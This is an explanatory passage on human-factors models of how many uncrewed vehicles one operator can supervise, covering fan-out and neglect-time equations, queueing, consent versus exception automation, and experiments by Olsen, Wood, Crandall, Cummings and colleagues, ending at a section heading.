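# Fan-out, neglect tolerance and models of how many vehicles one operator can supervise

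## Supervising many vehicles from one workstation

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground robot, boat or submarine with nobody on board. Directing one from a distance has usually taken at least one person, and often two or three. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have tried to find out how many vehicles one person could direct. They call this the operator's span of control, meaning the number of vehicles one operator supervises, or can supervise, at an acceptable level of performance. Most of their models are based on how long a vehicle can operate without help. If a drone flies well on its own for ten minutes, its operator can spend that time on other drones, but a drone that needs constant manual control leaves no time for others.

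Armed forces want each operator to supervise many vehicles, partly so that they need fewer people. In 2007 the American Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, described a growing military effort to move from many operators per vehicle to many vehicles per operator. Cheap drones have since added a second reason. On November 19, 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department hopes to reduce workload, respond faster and use low-cost drones in large numbers. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, also argue mainly from speed,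 because decisions take longer if an operator has to manage every drone separately. They develop such systems, so they have an interest in the answer.

### From flying to supervising

An operator who controls more than one vehicle relies on supervisory control, setting goals and intervening at intervals while automation steers each vehicle. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) modelled this kind of control for undersea machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The name comes from the office, where, as Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a supervisor gives staff a general directive, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the supervisor has to be involved.

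Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer must close a control loop by sensing what is happening, acting, and correcting its own errors without waiting for the person. The broad sense also covers a computer that only translates commands into detailed actions or condenses data for a display. The strict sense matters more here because a vehicle that cannot correct its own errors is hard to leave unattended. The supervisor repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the result. One supervisor with one computer can serve many lower-level control systems, which Sheridan and Hennessy call a "fanning out" of control.

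Cummings and colleagues divide the control of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop, navigation, gets it to the right places on time and keeps it out of threat areas and no-fly zones. In the outermost loop, someone watches the sensors and decides what the mission requires. All three loops also involve checking the health of the aircraft's systems. The outer loops fail if the inner ones do, so a person who flies by hand has to put flying first and has little attention left for the rest. Cummings and colleagues blame many Predator crashes on operators who got these priorities wrong. They also reviewed the experiments on supervising several drones at once and found that every research team had automated the innermost loop, though most didn't mention it.

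Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested 12 people on a simulator built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each person supervised four identical armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones took off with their routes and targets already planned. The operator had two screens, one with a map and the other with the schedule, a chat box and status messages from the aircraft.

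In one possible shift, drone 1 is on course for a high-priority target and needs nothing. A threat area appears across drone 2's route, so the operator drags a waypoint to one side. Drone 3 has reached its target, and the operator arms and fires the weapon before the time window closes. Drone 4 is running late, so the operator asks headquarters for a later strike time. The answer comes five seconds later, and it is almost certainly yes if the request is made 15 minutes ahead and always no at the last moment. Meanwhile, a superior officer has typed a question into the chat box, and drone 1 is circling at a loiter point until the operator orders it on. The operator does all this without touching a joystick. Over 30 minutes, 13 events forced a change of plan in the busy version of the experiment, compared with seven in the quiet version. The simulator ran several times faster than real time,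 so a real strike of this kind would take hours.

### One complex decision at a time

An operator cannot solve two small planning problems at the same time, such as finding a new route for drone 2 and rescheduling drone 4. Cummings and Mitchell write that people are "serial processors" for complex problems, switching quickly between tasks but working on only one at any moment. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, distinguishes two limits. The operator is a single channel, handling one input or output at a time however little information it carries, and also has limited capacity, a maximum rate of work that applies even when only one source needs attention.

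The number of vehicles one operator can supervise is limited partly by eyesight, because the eye sees fine detail only at the centre of gaze. An operator reading one display may miss something important on another. Memory is also a limit. People can hold about seven items in mind under normal conditions, but Moray puts the figure at about three when new items keep replacing old ones, as they usually do at a workstation.

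Psychologists have studied the one-at-a-time limit with much simpler tasks. A person gets two signals in quick succession and must give a separate response to each, such as pressing a button. The second response is delayed more when the signals are closer together. Even with choices this simple, the delay can reach half a second or more, according to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*. Perceiving the signals and moving the fingers can mostly overlap across the two tasks, but *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* explains that people have to choose the first response before they can choose the second.

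Researchers still dispute why the second task waits. One prominent model treats the bottleneck as a fixed part of mental structure, but *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes other accounts in which people choose to work in series as a strategy. *Cognitive control and meta-control in dual-task coordination* also notes models in which two tasks share capacity. The dispute probably matters less for the drone operator than it seems to. Suppose two requests arrive together and each needs 60 seconds of thought. An operator who takes them in turn finishes one after 60 seconds and the other after 120, while an operator who could split attention perfectly between them would finish both after 120. The step from button presses to a minute of replanning is a weaker part of the argument, because a half-second delay in a laboratory does not establish much about longer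 thought. The case that operators replan in series rests more on Moray's observation that people can consciously think about only one thing at a time.

### Requests in a line

If the operator handles one request at a time, simultaneous requests form a line, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, applies to them. It needs only a few terms. The arrival rate is the number of requests that reach the operator in a given period. The service time is the time the operator takes to deal with one request. Utilization is the share of working time in which the operator is busy. As long as the operator keeps up with the work,

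utilization = arrival rate × average service time.

If each of the 13 changes of plan in the busy 30-minute simulator session takes the operator 90 seconds, together they take 19.5 minutes, a utilization of 65 percent. On the same assumption, the seven changes in the quiet session give a utilization of 35 percent. Both figures are too low for the whole job because they leave out arming, firing and answering messages in the chat box.

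Vehicles will sometimes wait even when the operator is busy only 65 percent of the time, because requests arrive at uneven intervals. If each request takes 90 seconds to handle and one arrives 20 seconds after another, the second waits 70 seconds, even if the operator was idle five minutes earlier. Above 100 percent, work arrives faster than the operator can handle it, and the line grows until the rush ends. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance was already significantly worse among operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time. One drone may produce three requests while another produces none, so models such as the one in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* track tasks through the system rather than vehicles.

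### Consent and exception

Designers can shorten the line by changing what the automation requires from the operator. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and acts only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. The two are adjacent on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. When a busy operator answers late, the drone keeps circling and may lose its target under management by consent, but goes ahead with the action under management by exception.

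In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, the computer armed and fired the weapons once the rules of engagement allowed it, and gave the operator 30 seconds to object. An operator who spends 90 seconds planning a new route for another drone, without looking up, can miss that entire window.

Experiments have not settled which arrangement is better. In the review by Cummings and colleagues, one group of studies found that consent led to better performance, more trust and better situation awareness (the operator's perception and understanding of what is happening, and of what will happen next) with up to four drones. An experiment by Cummings and Mitchell found that exception improved performance in scheduling and carrying out tasks. Cummings and colleagues argue that consent can overload an operator who has several drones, because every proposal needs an answer. They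 say exception spares the operator that work but makes the automation's mistakes more likely to go unchecked, and they consider it potentially dangerous in military command, where so much is uncertain.

During the Iraq war in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system operated by exception, firing unless an operator vetoed the launch within roughly 15 seconds. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues treat this as a case of automation bias, the habit of relying on automated recommendations without checking them. They also mention confusing and often incorrect displays and a lack of training, so the deaths should not be attributed to the veto arrangement alone.

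### Three meanings of "can supervise"

The claim that one person can supervise six vehicles means almost nothing unless it is clear which of three questions it answers. If the only measure is whether drones stay busy, for example, a drone that strikes the wrong building on schedule counts as a success.

The usual question is how many vehicles an operator can keep working, with each performing above a set level and not sitting idle for long. This is a question about averages. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, model the typical pattern, in which each extra vehicle adds less to the mission than the one before, until adding another lowers the total.

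How many vehicles a person can supervise safely depends on the worst few minutes of the day. Suppose two drones lose their engines at the same moment, each can glide for two minutes, and the operator needs 90 seconds to land one safely. That leaves 30 seconds for the second drone, which crashes. Aviation regulators care about this worst case. ASSURE (2021), a group of universities working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, studied what a person must be able to do to supervise several drones in national airspace. At the time, US rules generally barred one person from operating more than one drone at once.

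The number of vehicles one operator can supervise also depends on how many decisions the operator can make well. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators approved or rejected plans from simulated combat aircraft. Because the plans were usually right, the operators came to accept them automatically, and they destroyed more things that were not targets when automation was higher. Aircraft can be fully employed and in no danger of crashing even when the operator's approvals are worth very little, so weapons approval needs its own calculation.

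Published figures mix these questions. Cummings and colleagues collected maximum numbers ranging from one drone, for an operator who had to navigate it and run its sensors without help, to 12 Tomahawk missiles that needed only high-level direction. Cummings and colleagues doubted that such numbers could be compared meaningfully, because the studies disagreed on what counts as control. In most of the studies, performance was considered acceptable if an expert observer judged it so.

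Some researchers object to asking how many robots one person can supervise. The survey chapter *Teams* reports the view that this question is ill-formed when robots mainly gather information, since one person may well be able to steer several robots while someone else is needed to interpret what their sensors show. The chapter also describes a proposal to ask instead how many people a fixed number of robots needs. That question seems more useful for staffing a control room, though most of the models start from a single operator.

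### Vehicles that are alike and independent

The early models deal with the first question, keeping vehicles working. They assume that the vehicles are alike, so one set of figures describes them all, and independent, so attending to one neither creates nor removes work on another. The operator's workload is then the attention one vehicle needs multiplied by the number of vehicles. If one drone needs ten minutes of attention in every hour, six drones take the whole hour.

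The fan-out equation calculates how many vehicles one operator can supervise from the time a vehicle performs acceptably without attention and the time the operator needs to restore it afterwards. It needs only these two inputs because it assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent of each other. The four drones in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator satisfy both assumptions. A boat and an aircraft under the same operator are not alike, and drones that divide a search area between them are not independent, because sending one elsewhere leaves a gap that another has to fill. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator breaks both assumptions, since Newsroom America describes its purpose as turning disparate systems into a coordinated team.

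## Neglect time, interaction time and the fan-out equation

The fan-out equation comes from computer scientists at Brigham Young University who were working on ground robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) start with one robot and plot its performance, such as how fast it is closing on its goal, against the time since its operator last attended to it. On a single trip, performance drops suddenly, because a simple robot drives at full speed until it reaches a tree and stops. The average over many trips, with trees at different distances, declines gradually.

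Neglect time (NT) is the expected time an operator can ignore a vehicle before this curve falls below the lowest performance the operator will accept. Interaction time (IT) is the time the operator must then spend on the vehicle to bring it back to acceptable performance.

"Acceptable" here must mean well above the threshold, because if the operator left the vehicle as soon as it crossed the threshold, the vehicle would need attention again at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, therefore end the interaction at peak performance, while Lewis, Chien and colleagues end it at a separate upper threshold.

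### Fitting interactions into a neglect time

Take a drone with a neglect time of 240 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds. After the operator has dealt with it, 240 seconds pass before it needs attention again. Other drones of the same kind take 30 seconds each, so the operator can deal with eight of them in that time. Counting the original drone, the operator can run nine. Crandall and colleagues derive the equation for fan-out (FO) in this way:

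FO = NT/IT + 1 = (NT + IT)/IT = 240/30 + 1 = 9.

The operator finishes with the ninth drone at 270 seconds, just as the first needs attention again. A tenth drone would lengthen the round to 300 seconds, and every drone would spend 30 seconds of each round waiting below the threshold. With a neglect time of 250 seconds, the equation gives 9.33, which rounds down to nine drones and leaves the operator ten spare seconds in each round.

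Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result through robot attention demand (RAD), the share of the operator's time that one vehicle takes up:

RAD = IT/(IT + NT) = 30/270 = 0.11.

The operator's free time is 1 − RAD, here 89 percent. Fan-out is 1/RAD because, if each drone takes a ninth of the operator's time, nine drones take all of it. At the predicted fan-out, the operator's utilization is 100 percent, which leaves no time for rest or for messages from headquarters.

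Attention demand is useful because researchers can measure it with a single robot. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a robot on a search-and-rescue task and solved puzzles whenever it left them time. A robot that could plan took up about 43 percent of the operator's time (a fan-out of 2.30) and one that could not took up about 60 percent (a fan-out of 1.66), so only the planning robot left enough time for a second one.

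### Activity time and overlap

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, use a different form of the equation:

FO = AT/IT.

Activity time (AT) is the time a vehicle makes effective progress after a command, whether or not the operator is watching it. It ends when the vehicle stops making progress, completes the command or receives a new one. Activity time can be longer than neglect time. For example, an operator who distrusts a robot's distance meter may watch the robot until it stops, so the robot is active but not neglected.

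Olsen and Wood connect the two through the overlap (O), the share of interaction time in which the vehicle is also active:

AT = O × IT + NT.

Dividing by IT gives AT/IT = NT/IT + O, so the two forms of the equation agree only if O is 1. For the example drone, both forms give a fan-out of nine if it keeps working while the operator deals with it. If it stops and waits for instructions, AT/IT gives eight.

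The two forms never differ by more than one vehicle. They differ because NT/IT + 1 is the number of drones the operator can serve, while AT/IT is the number working at any moment. If each drone stops during its interaction, an operator can still serve nine in rotation, but one of them is always standing still.

Olsen and Wood apply the concepts to two extreme cases. A driver steers almost the whole time a car is moving, so overlap is close to 1, neglect time is close to zero, and fan-out is 1. This is correct, since nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot does no work during a day of setup and then runs for days or months. If it runs for 30 days, AT/IT is 30.

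The factory answer is reasonable as long as the setups are spread out. If the factory changes its product and all 30 robots need a new setup on the same morning, one technician would need 30 days to get the last of them running. Fan-out describes a steady rotation, so it is a poor guide when all the robots need attention at once.

The activity-time form is still in use. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used it to choose fleet sizes for an experiment in which pilots wearing mixed-reality headsets supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots had three kinds of job. In early trials, launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds, flying one by hand after a GPS error or collision warning took 38, and replanning a route took 51. Weighted by how often each job came up, the average interaction time was 24.8 seconds. Each drone needed one of these jobs every 263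 seconds on average, which gave a fan-out of 10.6. Xu and colleagues tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

Their activity time is really the interval between interactions, which they estimated from event rates. On this reading, the calculation applies the utilization formula from queueing theory to a single drone. One job every 263 seconds, at 24.8 seconds per job, keeps the operator busy 9.4 percent of the time, so 10.6 such drones would keep the operator fully occupied.

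### What the operator does during an interaction

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

- monitoring and selection, in which the operator looks over all the vehicles and decides which one needs attention
- context switching, in which the operator works out what that vehicle was doing and what has gone wrong
- problem solving, in which the operator decides what it should do next
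- command expression, in which the operator enters the instruction

Monitoring and selection take longer with more vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich expect search time to grow with the number of vehicles or with its logarithm, and finding the best vehicle to help could take longer still. Software can remove this work by presenting the vehicles in a fixed order, but Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security guard who misses a quick break-in because the screen cycles through the cameras. Ranking vehicles by apparent need works better if the ranking is good. If the ranking is based on lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel stays at the top of the list even though the operator should abandon it.

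Context switching also increases with more vehicles, because they get into a wider variety of situations. An operator who returns to a robot with a forward-facing camera has to remember, or find out again, what is beside and behind it. Automatic selection may slow this down, since the operator does not know why the software chose that robot. Olsen and Goodrich think context switching is probably the largest contributor to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

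Problem solving depends much more on task difficulty and the operator's understanding of the vehicle than on fleet size. Command expression is a minor part of interaction time in Olsen and Wood's experience with several robots, but a bad design can change that. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might run alone for much longer, but its operator would spend much longer writing the orders. If neglect time doubled to 480 seconds and interaction time doubled to 60, fan-out would still be nine.

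If interaction time grows with the fleet, using a figure measured on one vehicle overestimates fan-out. Suppose the example drone needs 30 seconds of interaction when it is alone, and each additional drone adds one second of scanning and reorientation to every interaction. With nine drones, each interaction takes 38 seconds, so attending to the other eight takes 304 seconds, more than the 240 available. Eight drones are still too many, since seven interactions of 37 seconds take 259 seconds. The fan-out therefore falls from nine to seven, at which six interactions of 36 seconds take 216 seconds.

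The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of one type of robot, the effort per interaction rose along with fan-out. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, found slightly shorter interactions in larger teams. However, they count the time spent choosing a robot separately, so their interaction time leaves out one of the parts most likely to grow.

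### Measuring neglect time

Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood instead divided measured activity time by measured fan-out and called the result interaction effort. They treated it as a score for comparing interfaces and did not claim that it was a true time in seconds. It cannot be used to predict fan-out for the same trial, because the calculation would only return the measured fan-out.

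Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal, and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The results were much longer than the neglect times in actual use. Videotapes showed that operators redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short, safe goals because they did not trust it to get around obstacles. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time recorded during actual use, which fitted the equation better but depends on the operator as well as the robot.

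Crandall and colleagues used a secondary task to control how long the operator was away from a robot. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. A student could work with a robot for as long as they liked and then clicked a button to leave it. The software then kept the student away for a random period, between 5 and 60 seconds depending on the type of control, while they guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. The researchers recorded each robot's progress towards its goal as a fraction of the most it could have made at top speed.

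These records give one curve for how performance falls during neglect and another for how it recovers once the operator returns. Neglect time is how long performance takes to fall to the threshold. Interaction time is the average time operators spent on a robot after neglecting it for that long. The recovery curve also shows that performance can keep falling while the returning operator works out what is happening, so the operator has to come back before the robot reaches the threshold.

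The method showed clear differences between types of control. In mazes of moderate complexity, robots following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, were at or near zero. Crandall and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real robot in a condemned building, with eight students playing Tetris as the secondary task. Waypoint control again tolerated neglect better, but junction-by-junction control reached higher performance, largely because the real robot could not always locate itself exactly on the map.

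A designer can use this method to estimate fan-out without running a trial for every team size. But the estimate depends on the secondary task, since returning to a robot after doing a few sums may be easier than returning after dealing with eight other robots. Crandall and colleagues did not test how different secondary tasks change interaction time. The method also prevents operators from returning early, so it measures how long a robot can function alone rather than how long people choose to leave it.

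### Why there is no single neglect time

A vehicle's neglect time depends on its surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich point out that enlarging an area without changing its density of trees and rocks leaves a robot's neglect curve unchanged, but increasing the density shortens its neglect time. A neglect time measured in open country is therefore a poor guide to neglect time in a city.

Fan-out also depends on the threshold. Suppose the example drone's performance falls steadily from 100 percent to zero over 600 seconds. With a threshold of 60 percent, neglect time is 240 seconds and fan-out is nine. A threshold of 80 percent cuts these to 120 seconds and five drones, and a threshold of 40 percent raises them to 360 seconds and 13 drones. The figure of 13 may be too high, because Crandall and colleagues note that a vehicle left to decline further may take longer to recover. If recovery from 40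 percent takes 45 seconds instead of 30, fan-out is again nine, and the drones perform worse on average than with the 60 percent threshold. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

Designers can raise fan-out by making a vehicle worse. A slower robot, for example, takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can leave it for longer. If halving the example drone's speed doubles its neglect time to 480 seconds, fan-out rises to 17. But 17 drones at half speed cover as much ground as eight and a half at full speed, which is less than the original nine covered.

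Operators also differ in how long they wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced users gave a robot more time to recover on its own and stepped in only when they saw it failing or working inefficiently. One participant of intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.

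Neglect time also depends on team size. Crandall and Cummings found that it rose sharply in larger teams, partly because operators with only a few robots kept correcting them. Operators with more robots also sent them deeper into the maze, which made trips longer. As a result, NT/IT + 1 gave a higher fan-out when it was measured on larger teams. Xu and colleagues similarly found that pilots intervened by hand more often with 5 drones than with 15. A neglect time measured on a small team will probably give too low a fan-out.

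### When the premises fail

The equation holds when the vehicles are alike and independent, interaction time is constant, there is no waiting, and the operator responds the moment a vehicle needs help. If interaction time grows, the prediction is too high, as in the fall from nine drones to seven. The direction of the error is less obvious for some of the other assumptions.

Differences in neglect time also make the prediction too high. Suppose five drones each have an interaction time of 30 seconds, but four have a neglect time of 240 seconds and one has only 60. The average neglect time is 204 seconds, so the equation gives seven drones of this mix. But the drone with the shorter neglect time takes up a third of the operator's time and the others take up a ninth each, and dividing the operator's time by the average share gives only six. Mixing vehicle types may also lengthen context switching,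 because the operator has to recall what each type can do.

Crandall and colleagues offer a separate test for teams of different kinds of robots. A team is feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. The five drones fail this test because the demanding one can wait only 60 seconds, and dealing with the other four takes 120. The test seems too strict, because the operator could return to the demanding drone after every two of the others, leaving it for exactly 60 seconds at a time and each of the others for 150.

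When vehicles are not independent, the equation overestimates fan-out if they create work for one another and underestimates it if one instruction can direct several at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that, in the second case, the robots share the interaction time. In the example, if each 30-second command directs a group of four drones, the operator can run nine groups instead of nine single drones, which raises fan-out from 9 to 36.

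Waiting can also make the fan-out figure too high or too low, depending on what happens to a drone while it waits. Neglect time is an average, so some drones will need help after 100 seconds and others after 400, and their requests will sometimes coincide. Nine drones are too many if a waiting drone may crash, but may be too few if it only hovers, because an operator with nine irregular drones will sometimes have nothing to do and could use that time to help a tenth. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that, in simulations of robots surveying an area, the largest useful team always equals or exceeds the fan-out figure. The size of that team depends on how much neglect time and interaction time vary and on how the operator decides which robot to help next.

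The equation overestimates how many vehicles an inattentive operator can supervise, because a vehicle can drop below the threshold long before anyone notices. Cummings and Mitchell therefore treat the equation as an ideal upper bound and add wait times to it to get a more conservative bound.

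## Predicted fan-out compared with measured operators

To check a predicted fan-out, researchers have to measure how many vehicles people actually manage. Olsen and Wood describe two ways of doing this.

The more direct way to measure fan-out is to add robots until performance on the whole task, such as the time taken to find every target, stops improving. If six robots do better than five, but seven do no better than six, the measured fan-out is six. Olsen and Wood call this levelling-off the fan-out plateau. If the plateau could lie anywhere from four to 12 robots, finding it means testing nine team sizes. With ten people at each size and a 20-minute task, that is 30 hours of trials for one design, and some realistic tasks take several hours each.

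The quicker way to measure fan-out is to give an operator more robots than anyone could handle and count how many are active. Software checks all the robots at regular intervals and averages the number active. If an operator has 18 robots and an average of five are active, the measured fan-out is five. Olsen and Wood acknowledge that the surplus robots add to the operator's mental load, but they don't expect this to spoil comparisons between designs.

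Counting active robots also requires defining "active". In Olsen and Wood's simulation, a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, so they counted every moving robot as active. A more capable robot may have to back away from an obstacle, which makes its progress harder to judge.

### When the task runs out of work

Both methods underestimate fan-out when the task cannot use more robots, which Olsen and Wood call task saturation. If there is one target and a robot is already heading for it, a second robot adds nothing, even if the operator has attention to spare.

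In Olsen and Wood's early trials, people searched a simulated maze with robots that all started in one corner, so only a few could work along the edge of the explored area at once. As that area grew, people kept using the leading robots and left the others behind. Olsen and Wood solved this by spreading the robots around the outside of the maze. They also found that the task saturated much earlier if people could see the whole maze from the start, because they only had to plan routes to known targets. In all later trials, each part of the maze stayed hidden until a robot reached it.

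Even then, the number of active robots varied during a session, because it took time to get many robots moving and the number fell again as they found the targets. An average over the whole session therefore includes periods when something other than the operator's attention limited how many robots were active.

### The robot races

The first participants were students paid for their time, and some made little effort. Videotapes showed that they could plainly have managed more robots than they did. Olsen and Wood therefore turned the trials into races. Eight people sat in a room at identical workstations, worked on the same mazes, and competed for cash prizes in every race. Measured fan-out became much higher and more uniform, so it depends partly on how hard people try.

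Each person had 18 simulated robots with which to find ten targets, and directed a robot by dragging a marker to where it should go. There were three types of robot:

- simple robots drove straight towards the marker and stopped at the first obstacle
- bounce robots bounced off obstacles and kept going as long as they could get closer to the marker, but got stuck in dead ends
- planning robots detected every obstacle within a fixed distance and planned a path around them, which got them out of small dead ends but not large ones

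In the first competition, obstacles filled 35 percent of the maze. Each person ran two races with simple robots and three with each of the other types, which made 64 runs in all. The second competition was identical except that obstacles filled 22 percent of the maze.

| Robot type | Obstacle density | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
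| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out rose with the robots' ability and fell as obstacles became denser. Reducing the number of obstacles raised fan-out by 78 percent for planning robots, but by only 26 percent for simple robots and 14 percent for bounce robots.

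Interaction effort, the last column, is activity time divided by fan-out. All the robots had the same interface, so Olsen and Wood reasoned that interaction effort should be the same for every type if the fan-out equation holds. They found no statistically significant difference between the types at either density.

A third competition repeated the first on a screen with half the resolution in each direction, so people had to scroll around the maze. Fan-out fell to 1.12 for simple robots, 2.47 for bounce robots and 3.97 for planning robots. Interaction effort rose by 46 percent for simple robots and by about 25 percent for the other two, although all three still shared one interface. Olsen and Wood explain that people with simple robots could barely keep one going and spent nearly all their time entering commands, the part of the job that scrolling slows most.

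The fourth competition varied the robots' speed. At speeds of 3, 6 and 9 units, simple robots had fan-outs of 2.54, 1.21 and 0.89, so at speed 9 people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. As the speed of bounce robots rose from 3 to 15, their fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the fall in effort to having fewer robots to monitor and fewer changes of context.

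The slowest bounce robots had the highest fan-out but covered the least ground. The number of active robots multiplied by their speed, a rough measure of ground covered, was 13 at the lowest speed and 24 at the highest.

### Is the validation circular?

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time before anyone used the robots, which would have been a more independent test. This failed partly because operators stepped in early, and partly because there was no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with its operator's attention to it. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time in the same sessions as fan-out and calculated interaction effort from the two.

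This makes the validation partly circular, which a little arithmetic shows. Suppose someone gives 200 commands in 600 seconds, and each command keeps a robot active for 14.4 seconds on average. The robots are then active for 2,880 seconds between them, so an average of 4.8 are active at any moment. Dividing activity time by fan-out gives 14.4/4.8 = 3 seconds, which is also 600 seconds divided by 200 commands. In general, with N commands in a session of length T,

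FO = N × AT/T, so AT/FO = T/N.

Interaction effort measured this way is the average time between commands. Using this interval as the interaction time guarantees that the fan-out equation holds, whatever the operator was doing.

The races did show that people gave commands at a fairly steady rate, about one every three seconds (assuming the times are in seconds), whichever robots they had. If they had slowed down with the more capable robots, the equation would have predicted the effect of better robots poorly. But the interval between commands equals interaction time only if the operator is never idle. That is plausible for someone controlling 18 robots with a prize at stake, but much less so for someone supervising four drones that need help every few minutes.

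The evidence for a steady rate is also fairly weak. In the second competition, interaction effort was 26 percent higher for bounce robots than for planning robots, but Olsen and Wood treated the two as equal because the difference was not statistically significant. In the third, they treated increases of a similar size as evidence that the small screen was worse. With eight people in each competition, a real difference could have gone undetected.

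### Predicting a three-robot team from one robot

A better test uses measurements from one group of people to predict the results of another. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) first described such a test in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, and Crandall and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2005.

The researchers first tested 13 people, using secondary tasks to control how long each person was away from a robot. Some robots needed an instruction at every junction. Others used region control, in which the operator drops a marker on the map and the robot explores its own way there. Each person did six five-minute sessions in simulated mazes, which the researchers sorted into three levels of complexity by number of dead ends.

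The measurements give a robot's average performance for a given share of the operator's time. To predict a team's performance, Crandall and colleagues looked for the division of time that gives the highest average across the robots, with the shares adding up to no more than 100 percent. Suppose a robot performs at 60 percent of its capacity with 40 percent of the operator's time, and at 50 percent with 30 percent. Three robots cannot all have the larger share, since that would take 120 percent. One can have 40 percent and the others 30 percent each, for an average performance of 53 percent. If each robot has to travel 250 feet at a top speed of 30 inches a second, perfect driving would take 100 seconds, and the predicted time is 100/0.53, or about 188 seconds.

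A second group then ran teams of three robots until each team had collected nine goals. The group had 24 people according to the 2005 account and 23 according to the earlier one. There were four types of team, with zero, one, two or three junction-controlled robots and the rest region-controlled. Each type was tested on three levels of maze, which made 12 conditions with nine to 15 runs each.

Predicted and observed completion times agreed closely in most conditions, especially in the easier mazes. In complex mazes, teams with two or three junction-controlled robots finished much sooner than predicted. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the design of the task, which let any robot collect any goal. Operators therefore parked robots in different parts of the maze and ignored each one until a goal appeared nearby. The prediction method assumes that robots work independently, but this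 strategy relied on the robots sharing the same goals.

The method put the four kinds of team in almost exactly the right order, so it could help a designer choose between them. The study did not test fan-out, because every team had three robots. However, the predictions were worst in the conditions where the method implied that two robots would do as well as three, and people who were free to change their strategy found a use for the third.

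### Changing the size of the team

Crandall and Cummings varied the number of robots in a 2007 experiment, in which twelve people each did six eight-minute sessions with two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had to fetch objects from an unmapped maze, and any robots still inside when time ran out were lost. To make a robot pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for examining video from a real robot. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

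The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they went deeper into the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the observed fan-out at four to six, and note that the best team size depends on the relative value of objects and robots. If one robot is worth ten objects, for example, a safer team of four looks better than a team of six.

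They then used the data from each team size to predict fan-out by four methods, and none of the methods consistently gave an answer between four and six:

- Counting active robots gave about four with the eight-robot teams, but less with smaller teams. The count can never exceed the number of robots available, so this method needs a surplus. It also counts robots that are busy without doing anything useful.
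- The equation NT/IT + 1 gave four to six when the data came from teams of six or eight, but its answer rose almost in proportion to the size of the team measured.
- Adding wait times to the equation gave much steadier answers, but they were too low.
- The method that Crandall and colleagues had used for three-robot teams predicted a fan-out of three from teams of two, four and eight, and five from teams of six.

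The problem with NT/IT + 1 was mostly that neglect time grew with team size, since interaction time differed by only 2.34 seconds between the smallest and largest teams. This makes it harder for a designer to predict a large team's performance from tests of a small one, which is the main reason for having a model.

### Simulating teams that nobody has tested

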